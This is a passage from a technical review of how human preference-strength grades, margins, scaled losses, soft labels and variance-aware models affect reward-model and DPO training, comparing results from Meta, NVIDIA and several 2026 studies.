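Meta removed the margin from the loss when it trained Llama 3 in 2024, reporting that the margin helped less as the data grew. It gave no accuracy figures, but the explanation is plausible because a reward model trained on more comparisons can learn more about preference strength from the choices alone.

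Meta asked annotators to grade their preferred response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" than the other. It used only the comparisons with the top two grades to train the reward model and, later, the language model.

The filter may have made margins less useful. With Llama 2's large margins, every remaining pair would have had a margin of 2 or 3, so the margins would have carried much less information about strength. Meta does not say whether it measured the shrinking gains before or after filtering.

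Discarding weak grades is equivalent to a scaled loss with a multiplier of 1 for the top two grades and 0 for the others. Unlike margins, it doesn't inflate score differences, and confusing "better" with "significantly better" has no effect. But annotators' habits matter a great deal at the boundary between "slightly better" and "better". An annotator who rarely goes above "slightly better" has almost no influence on the model, while one who exaggerates has full influence, even when they choose the wrong response.

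Meta also created clear preferences without relying on grades. For some prompts, annotators edited the response they had chosen or told the model how to improve it. Meta then trained the reward model to rank the edited response above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected.

Meta's description is now two years old, so its current practice may differ.

### NVIDIA's comparison of three losses

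HelpSteer2-Preference provides the closest comparison of ways to use human grades. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the same pairs with the ordinary loss, the margin loss and the scaled loss. They tested all three losses starting from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and again starting from a model they had already trained to predict annotators' separate helpfulness ratings. The table gives the RewardBench scores.

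| Loss | Starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The ratings model scored 93.0 before any training on preferences. Further training with the ordinary loss lowered its score slightly, the margin loss left it unchanged, and only the scaled loss raised it. Ratings alone were about as useful as preferences alone, since 93.0 is close to the 92.7 that the scaled loss reached from the first starting point.

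The averages are identical at 91.5, but the category scores differ widely. Compared with the ordinary loss, margins raised the safety score by 4.1 points but lowered the reasoning score by 3.1. They also lowered the score by 1.8 points in the category where models must tell a great answer from a good one. That decline resembles Llama 2's loss of accuracy on similar pairs, though each figure is a single score without a margin of error.

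The scaled loss was tested on unusually favourable data, because NVIDIA's filter probably left few strong grades for the wrong response. Developers with only one grade per pair can't filter this way, so the 1.2-point advantage may not hold for their data.

Wang and colleagues also used the three losses to train a language model through direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO scores a response by dividing the model's current probability of writing it by the probability before training, then taking the logarithm and multiplying by a constant. Training raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

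The resulting models performed almost equally well. On AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo, and the win rate is corrected for length. The model trained with the ordinary loss won 40.4% of comparisons, the one trained with margins 41.1%, and the one trained with the scaled loss 41.0%, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the win rates were 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, in the same order. The paper ranks the scaled version first and takes this as a sign that strength matters, but the differences are far too small to support that.

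Other training choices mattered much more than strength grades. With the same reward model, changing the reinforcement learning algorithm from PPO to REINFORCE raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 58.6% to 85.0%.

### Can accurate strength information help?

Some newer studies use AI scores in place of human grades. They show what a developer might gain from grades with little error, but they can't show whether people grade reliably.

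Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, whose response scores come from language models. They compared ordinary DPO with versions that used a constant margin of 1, margins equal to the difference in AI scores, or a loss scaled according to that difference. They also tested their own method, DPO-PoP, which uses judgements of which preference is stronger. They derived those judgements from the AI scores too.

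DPO-PoP's margins come from the model's own scores, so they change during training and can grow without limit. To address this, the researchers capped the margins and calculated them with a slowly updated copy of the model. They paired preferences in two ways. Balanced pairing uses every preference as the stronger one equally often, while random pairing uses strong preferences in that role more often and so gives them more influence.

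| Method | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Win rate against ordinary DPO | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | | 11.7% |
| Constant margin | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Margin from AI scores | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Scaled loss from AI scores | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, balanced pairing | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
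| DPO-PoP, random pairing | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The constant margin serves as a control, which Llama 2's test lacked. Replacing it with margins based on the AI scores added 1.7 points on RewardBench and 6.4 points to the win rate against ordinary DPO, so information about strength can help beyond the effect of simply having a margin.

These conditions are close to ideal, however. The same AI scores determined both which response was better and by how much, so a strong grade could never favour the response with the lower score. The reward model that judged the win rates was also trained on UltraFeedback, so it had similar preferences. On AlpacaEval 2, which used a different judge, margins from AI scores gained only 0.7 points.

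Balanced pairing raised accuracy on UltraFeedback by almost nine points over ordinary DPO, but the resulting model gave worse answers than one trained with random pairing. Chittepu and colleagues found that the balanced-pairing model classified weak preferences better and strong ones worse, and they suspect it overfitted to noise in the weak ones. This supports Meta's view that accuracy on clear pairs matters most, and it casts doubt on using average accuracy to predict how useful a reward model will be.

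In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger, and the researchers trained every model on only 5,000 preferences. DPO-PoP won 62.2% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, against 56.9% for margins from AI scores and 50.7% for the scaled loss. Overall RewardBench scores ranged only from 73.1% to 73.8%. The scaled loss had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback, at 64.0%, even though its answers were hardly better than those of ordinary DPO. NVIDIA's experiments similarly produced a higher reward model score but no clear improvement in the language model trained with DPO.

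### Human grades with a learned scale

*Act-Adaptive Margin* and several other proposals replace human grades with quantities the model calculates, but *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* uses them. It trained language models on HelpSteer3's averaged and filtered grades, with margins of 1, 2 and 3. A separate reward model then scored their answers against those of models trained with ordinary DPO. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter model on 800 prompts.

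| Method | How it uses human grades | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | As margins | 54.8% |
| MMPO | As target probabilities | 45.8% |
| SimPO | Not at all | 58.9% |
| Margins with length correction | As margins | 56.6% |
| Margins with length correction and a learned scale | As margins | 65.3% |

Plain margins helped a little. The 95% interval for their win rate was 51.4% to 58.2%, which excludes 50%. With a 1-billion-parameter model, however, the win rate was 50.6%.

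MMPO treats the grades as probabilities. In this experiment, it trained the model as if 90% of people would agree with a "slightly better" verdict, 98.8% with "better" and 99.9% with "much better", and it did worse than training that ignored the grades. The researchers had chosen these values from four settings in earlier tuning, so a different conversion might work better. Still, the result fits the earlier point that a grade is not an estimate of how many people agree.

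SimPO uses no human strength grades. It subtracts the same margin from every comparison and divides each response's log-probability by its length, yet it beat fixed margins based on human grades. SimPO also differs from DPO in other ways, so its result doesn't mean the grades are useless, but it shows that other design choices can matter more.

The best method also learns a scale between 0.5 and 2 for each prompt. It subtracts the margin from the score difference, then divides the result by the scale. A larger scale makes the loss less sensitive near the margin, which should help on prompts where the comparison is unreliable. To find the scales, the researchers split the prompts into five groups and trained five auxiliary models, each on four of the groups. They compared each model's score differences on the remaining group with the margins, and trained a small network to predict a suitable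 scale from the prompt.

Removing the learned scale reduced the win rate from 65.3% to 56.6%, so most of the method's advantage depends on the scale. On AlpacaEval 2, the method won 21.6% of comparisons with the learned scale and 17.8% without it, while ordinary DPO won 16.4%. The version without the scale still used the grades, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the grades contribute to the full method.

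The learned scale may not measure human disagreement either. The paper proves that known margins can determine a prompt's scale only when the prompt has several comparisons whose margins can't all be differences between fixed response scores. Only 12 of HelpSteer3's 22,756 training prompts meet this condition. For the rest, the network must generalise from other prompts, and its scale may reflect difficulty or the auxiliary models' errors. Response length can also produce apparent differences in scale, so the best version corrects for it.

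The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. Each method had one training run, so another run could change the order of methods with similar results.

### Agreement was more useful than stated grades

Kaufmann and colleagues directly tested annotators' strength grades against other signals of strength by training reward models on MultiPref. Their method, ResponseRank, ranks comparisons by strength within small groups and trains the model to give stronger preferences larger score differences. For grades and response times, each group contained comparisons from only one annotator. The researchers repeated each experiment 30 times, each time dividing the data differently into training and test sets.

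They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark. Using stated grades of "slight" or "clear" raised the score by 0.6 points over the ordinary loss. If the grades had no real effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. Ranking the comparisons by agreement among four annotators raised the score by 3.0 points, and matched the ordinary loss's score with about 30% fewer pairs.

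Agreement has an advantage over stated grades because it directly, if roughly, measures what a Bradley-Terry score difference represents. The stated grades had only two levels, and ResponseRank could learn from them only when a group contained both. A finer scale might therefore work better, though MultiPref's low weighted kappa suggests that noise was a large part of the problem.

Measuring agreement is also expensive. Using 30% fewer pairs doesn't save enough to pay for three extra annotators on each remaining pair, but a project that already collects several judgements per pair can measure agreement at no extra cost.

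Response times didn't improve models trained on MultiPref. People often decide faster when a preference is strong, but MultiPref's annotators also graded strength, judged several qualities and gave reasons, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice. Response times did help in artificial datasets, where training with ResponseRank matched training with the ordinary loss while using 61 to 83% of the data. However, a formula generated those times from known differences in quality, so they were designed to reflect preference strength.

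The researchers also trained a model on randomly ranked comparisons. It still predicted held-out MultiPref choices better than their main baseline, which was trained with the ordinary loss for three passes over the data, but it did no better on RewardBench 2. A ranking loss seems to reduce overfitting even when the ranking is random. Meta tested Llama 2's margins on comparisons from the same batches as the training data, so part of the small gain from those margins could also come from the form of the loss rather than the grades.

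### Should developers discard weak preferences?

Meta's filter for Llama 3 seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that low-confidence judgements about summaries were worth keeping. Whether it is better to filter out such judgements may depend on the training method.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with large, medium or small differences in AI ratings. Results worsened as the differences shrank. One possible reason is the known problem that DPO training on similar responses lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one.

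They therefore used DPO only on the clearer pairs, starting with the largest rating differences. They then trained the model to reproduce the chosen response from each of the 7,387 pairs with differences below 0.5, without using the rejected one. This gave a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than discarding those pairs.

The results were mixed. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4% with the new method. On Arena-Hard, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across benchmarks. Applying the new method to all pairs with differences below 1 reduced the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 6.5%, and raising that threshold to 1.5 reduced it to 3.8%.

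These results don't contradict OpenAI's. Its summarisation team trained a reward model, which scores text but doesn't generate it, so it can't make a good response less likely to appear. A small difference in AI ratings also differs from a weak human preference, which may reflect a real difference in taste.

### Training on disagreement itself

Developers with several annotators per pair can train the reward model on soft labels instead of strength grades. A soft label is the share of annotators who prefer response A. If three of four prefer A, the model learns to predict a 75% chance that an annotator prefers A. With a majority label, training would keep pushing the two responses' scores apart as if all four had agreed.

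Soft labels from few annotators are rough estimates. If 83.6% of people prefer A, four annotators will all choose it about 49% of the time, and the soft label will be 100% instead of 83.6%. These errors average out only if the model learns from many similar pairs. Training on each annotator's label separately, with equal weight for each pair, gives the same loss as training on the soft label. Preserving disagreement in the data this way doesn't guarantee that it appears in the scores, as Zhang and colleagues' models showed.

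Even perfect soft labels have a limitation in an ordinary reward model, which can only represent disagreement by bringing two scores closer together. A small difference may mean that everyone finds two answers about equally good, or that half of the annotators love one answer and the other half hate it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, address this with a model that predicts both an average score $\mu$ and a spread $s$ for each response. The chance of preferring A is then

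$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose A's average is 1 point higher than B's. If both responses have a spread of 0.5, about 92% of people prefer A. If both have a spread of 2, only about 64% do.

Choices alone don't determine the spread, because doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every probability unchanged. Since annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the scaling factor could differ between prompts, so a large spread on one prompt wouldn't necessarily mean more disagreement than a small spread on another.

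Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two quality thresholds and extra labels that place each response below both, between them or above both. Suppose the thresholds are -1 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the lower threshold and a 16% chance of exceeding the upper one, its average quality is 0 and its spread is 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the spread is 2.

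They report better reward models and better language models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3. The experiments don't test strength grades, because the human data consists of choices and the quality labels come from an outside reward model or an AI judge. These labels give the model information about quality that an ordinary reward model doesn't receive, which may explain part of the improvement. Because each response gets one label based on one AI score, the predicted spread may partly reflect how hard that score is to predict rather than how much people disagree.

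Zhang and colleagues had already trained reward models to predict distributions of ratings, in order to identify diverging preferences. Some predicted an average and a spread, and others the probability of each possible rating. A developer could use such a model to find cases where the average score is high but some annotators object strongly, which neither a margin nor a multiplier can reveal.

LogNormal MixDPO, another method from 2026, represents variation in how decisively people choose. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the method won 48.1% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on HelpSteer3, which is no improvement. But NVIDIA's filter had already removed most of the disagreement from that data, and training used one combined label per pair, so the method had little variation to learn from.
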